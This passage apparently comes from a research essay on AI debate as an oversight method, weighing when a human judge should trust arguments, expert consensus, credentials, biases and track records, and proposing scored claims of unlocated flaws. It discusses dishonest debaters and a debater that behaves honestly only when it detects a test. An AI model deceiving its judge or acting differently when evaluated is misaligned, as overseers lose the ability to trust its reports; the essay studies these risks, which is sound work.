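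Such grounds can be good. Fantl suggests that when something feels obvious, the feeling may sum up a lifetime of evidence. But the debater can't show the judge that evidence. She can only report the feeling, and her opponent can claim to have one too. After the same debate, she may be entitled to 99% confidence and the judge to hardly more than 50%. Barnes and Christiano did not expect better debating to close this gap, and had begun to look for other ways to establish when to trust what a model has learned from data.

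### Declining to be persuaded

The judge has to decide how to treat arguments in general. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019, recommends ignoring many of them. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and then found the same of the rebuttals to the rebuttals.

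Alexander changed his mind after reading other unorthodox authors. Each seemed to have proved his case, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. If five incompatible theories all seem proven, at least four are false, so a reader who feels he has seen a proof is right at most one time in five. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

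He justifies this in Bayesian terms. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a listener should keep their earlier opinion. He follows this rule mainly in fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, though he thinks most people should follow it nearly everywhere.

The policy's weakness is that it preserves bad opinions as well as good ones. Alexander notes that people defend themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird, and that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He also admits that only people who do follow arguments can discover that something basic is wrong. Deferring to respectable opinion is also risky. A law student who commented on the essay had found very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization while researching the history of eugenics. When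 the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only one justice dissented, and he gave no reasons.

The policy is also of limited use to a judge in an AI debate, who may start with no opinion. Staying at 50% confidence protects the judge from deception but doesn't answer the question. If judges ignored every argument during training, honest debaters would receive no more reward than dishonest ones.

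### Whether laypeople should weigh arguments at all

Michael Huemer, in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three strategies for publicly debated issues. Credulity means adopting the view that most experts hold, Skepticism means suspending judgment at once, and Critical Thinking means assessing the evidence and arguments for oneself. Teachers usually recommend the third. Huemer compares this advice to telling a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore doctors and diagnose himself.

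If the experts agree, a layperson who thinks the issue through will either reach the same view, and gain nothing, or reach a different one, probably by mistake. If the experts disagree, even people with their advantages seem unreliable on the question, and a layperson is unlikely to do better. Huemer therefore recommends Credulity in the first case and Skepticism in the second. He adds that a professor would not adopt a theory of ethics merely because a student had thought about it critically and accepted it. If the student's critical thinking is too unreliable to convince the professor, it is hard to see why it should convince the student.

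One objection is that a layperson could give most weight to the experts and some to their own assessment. Huemer answers that the gain would be tiny and that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. The second point is fair, but the gain need not be tiny. In his own example, one measuring device is right 80% of the time and another 60%. If their errors are independent and either answer is equally likely at the start, the weaker device should never overrule the stronger one. But the stronger device's answer is about 86% likely to be right when the two agree, and only about 73% when they disagree. Someone who wants to be at least 75% sure before acting would therefore benefit from using both.

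Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and ties its value instead to forming and using a "critical identity." That may be a reason to teach critical thinking, but it doesn't help a juror decide which expert is right. A more practical objection is that someone who defers to experts must first work out who the experts are and whether they agree, which already takes critical thinking. Huemer allows for something like this when he accepts that laypeople may do better to judge for themselves if they have good reason to think bias has kept the experts from examining an issue properly.

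His argument fits AI debate badly for another reason. He treats disagreement as a sign that the question is too hard for the experts, but debaters with assigned sides disagree because one of them has to defend a wrong answer, even when the question is easy. Their disagreement is therefore no reason for the judge to give up. Debates made the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment much more accurate, and they would have missed that gain if they had adopted Skepticism immediately. Skepticism makes more sense when the case rests entirely on a long argument in which neither side can find a flaw.

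### Evidence from outside the argument

A judge who can't rely on the arguments can use Goldman's other four sources of evidence, which vary in how well they handle the two problems.

| Evidence | Coached speaker | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Helps if the other experts are independent | Helps if they have their own grounds for the answer |
| Meta-experts and credentials | Expose impostors, but not coached experts | Little help |
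| Interests and biases | Help if one side has more to gain | A reason to distrust a lone adviser, but not to prefer one of two debaters |
| Track record | Probably the best evidence | Shows how reliable a system is, but not which of two copies is right |

A large number of experts on one side can mean very little. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If expert *X* accepts a hypothesis *H* and expert *Y* then accepts it too, the likelihood ratio for their agreement is

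[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

If *Y* is just as likely to follow *X* when *H* is false as when it is true, the second factor is 1, and *Y*'s agreement adds no evidence for *H*. This holds even if *Y* follows *X* only 40% of the time. *Y*'s agreement adds evidence only if *Y* would sometimes have noticed that *X* was wrong, by doing separate research or by examining *X*'s reasons critically.

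Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time. Ten experts who all copy one leader count as a single expert, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Three independent experts on the other side have a combined ratio of about 12.7. A judge who started at 50% should be about 84% confident that the three are right. Goldman therefore denies that creationists would deserve more credence than evolutionary scientists if they outnumbered them.

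Consensus works well against a coached speaker, because a lawyer who coaches one geologist has not coached all the others. Against an obfuscated argument, its value depends on what the judge asks. Ten physicists could probably say whether water goes equally far from both pipes, some from theory and others from experience. If the judge asked them to find the mistake in an argument with a thousand steps, all ten might fail for the same reason, and ten failures would be hardly more informative than one. Asking many copies of a single AI model also adds little, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. If only the debaters can answer a question, there is no outside consensus to consult.

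Goldman argues that credentials are also a kind of consensus, because the people who award a degree confirm that its holder has mastered what they regard as the basic methods and facts of the field. Checking credentials would have exposed Dr. Fox, the actor who lectured on game theory. It helps much less when both witnesses are professors, and almost not at all against obfuscation, where one fully qualified debater loses to another.

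Goldman considers experts' interests among the easier things for a layperson to find out. He cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap may arise because companies fund studies of the drugs they expect to do well. Goldman adds that a bias can affect a whole field, for instance when researchers exaggerate their findings to attract funding, which makes the field's consensus and credentials suspect too.

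Fantl is inclined to think that a source's bias can be a reason to discount an argument even when one can't find a flaw in it. He has no decisive argument for this, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. That point matters less when nobody can inspect the argument thoroughly. If a salesman gives a buyer a 60-page proof that his product is safe, the buyer has good reason to consider why the salesman wrote it.

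A track record is useful because some statements that only experts can assess today become easy for anyone to check later. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which anyone there can check that day by looking up. A mechanic who repeatedly gets broken air conditioners working again has similar evidence of expertise, since he is unlikely to have picked the right repair each time by luck. Coaching improves how a witness sounds but doesn't change whether the witness's past predictions were right. Goldman concedes that a juror can't collect such records during a trial.

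Developers can compile extensive track records for AI systems. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) proposes that people should by default defer to systems that have proved more reliable than they are. The exceptions include questions outside the field in which the system has been validated and cases where a comparably reliable authority disagrees. The second exception always applies in a debate between two copies of one model, but the model's record may still justify believing the answer it gives when it isn't debating.

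### Scoring claims of unlocated flaws

A more specific track record might help with obfuscated arguments. Debaters could be allowed to say "there is a flaw I cannot locate" and to attach a probability to it. The judge would score the claim whenever the right answer later became known. Barnes and Christiano already used scoring rules for the probabilities that debaters gave to ordinary claims, and the same method would work here. A simple rule would deduct the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if there is a flaw and 0 if there isn't. A debater who thinks the chance is 50% but says 90% expects to lose 0.41 points, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%.

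The proposal could use knowledge the debater can't explain. Suppose that in past debates, a debater made this claim against 90% of the arguments with false conclusions and 10% of those with true ones. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises a judge's confidence that the conclusion is false from 50% to 90%. The judge doesn't need to know whether the debater relies on theory, experience or an uneasy feeling. This is indirect argumentative justification again, except that the judge has measured how reliable the sign is.

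The scores should depend on whether the conclusion was false, because a long argument for a true conclusion may well contain a harmless mistake. A debater who claimed a flaw in every long argument would nearly always be right.

A dishonest debater could make the same claim against a sound argument, and if the two debaters are copies of one model, they have the same track record. The scoring therefore also has to discourage false claims in the current debate. Suppose a false claim gains one point if it goes unchecked, and the judge eventually checks one claim in a hundred. The penalty must then be more than 99 points for lying to lose points on average. On the hard problems in Boudreau and McCubbins's math experiment, fines likewise worked better than random checks.

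If the answer can never be checked, no penalty is large enough. Developers could still test debaters on other questions whose answers are known. They might take computer-verified proofs, write them out in ordinary language and alter one step in some of them so that the conclusion no longer holds. This would supply thousands of test cases. But a debater that could tell the tests from real debates might be honest only in the tests. Even an honest debater might be good at sensing errors in altered proofs but poor at sensing them in forecasts or medical advice, which is Lange's first exception. Opponents would also learn to make arguments that don't arouse the other side's suspicion, since training would reward them for it.

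If the debater's record is so good, the judge could also skip the debate and ask the debater for the answer. The proposal makes most sense if recognizing a suspicious argument is easier than answering the question, as it may be for a reviewer who has read many bad proofs. Researchers could use questions with known answers to test whether AI systems have this ability. The judge would have to assume that the ability carries over to a question such as whether a plan will still look wise in a hundred years, and could not find out in time.
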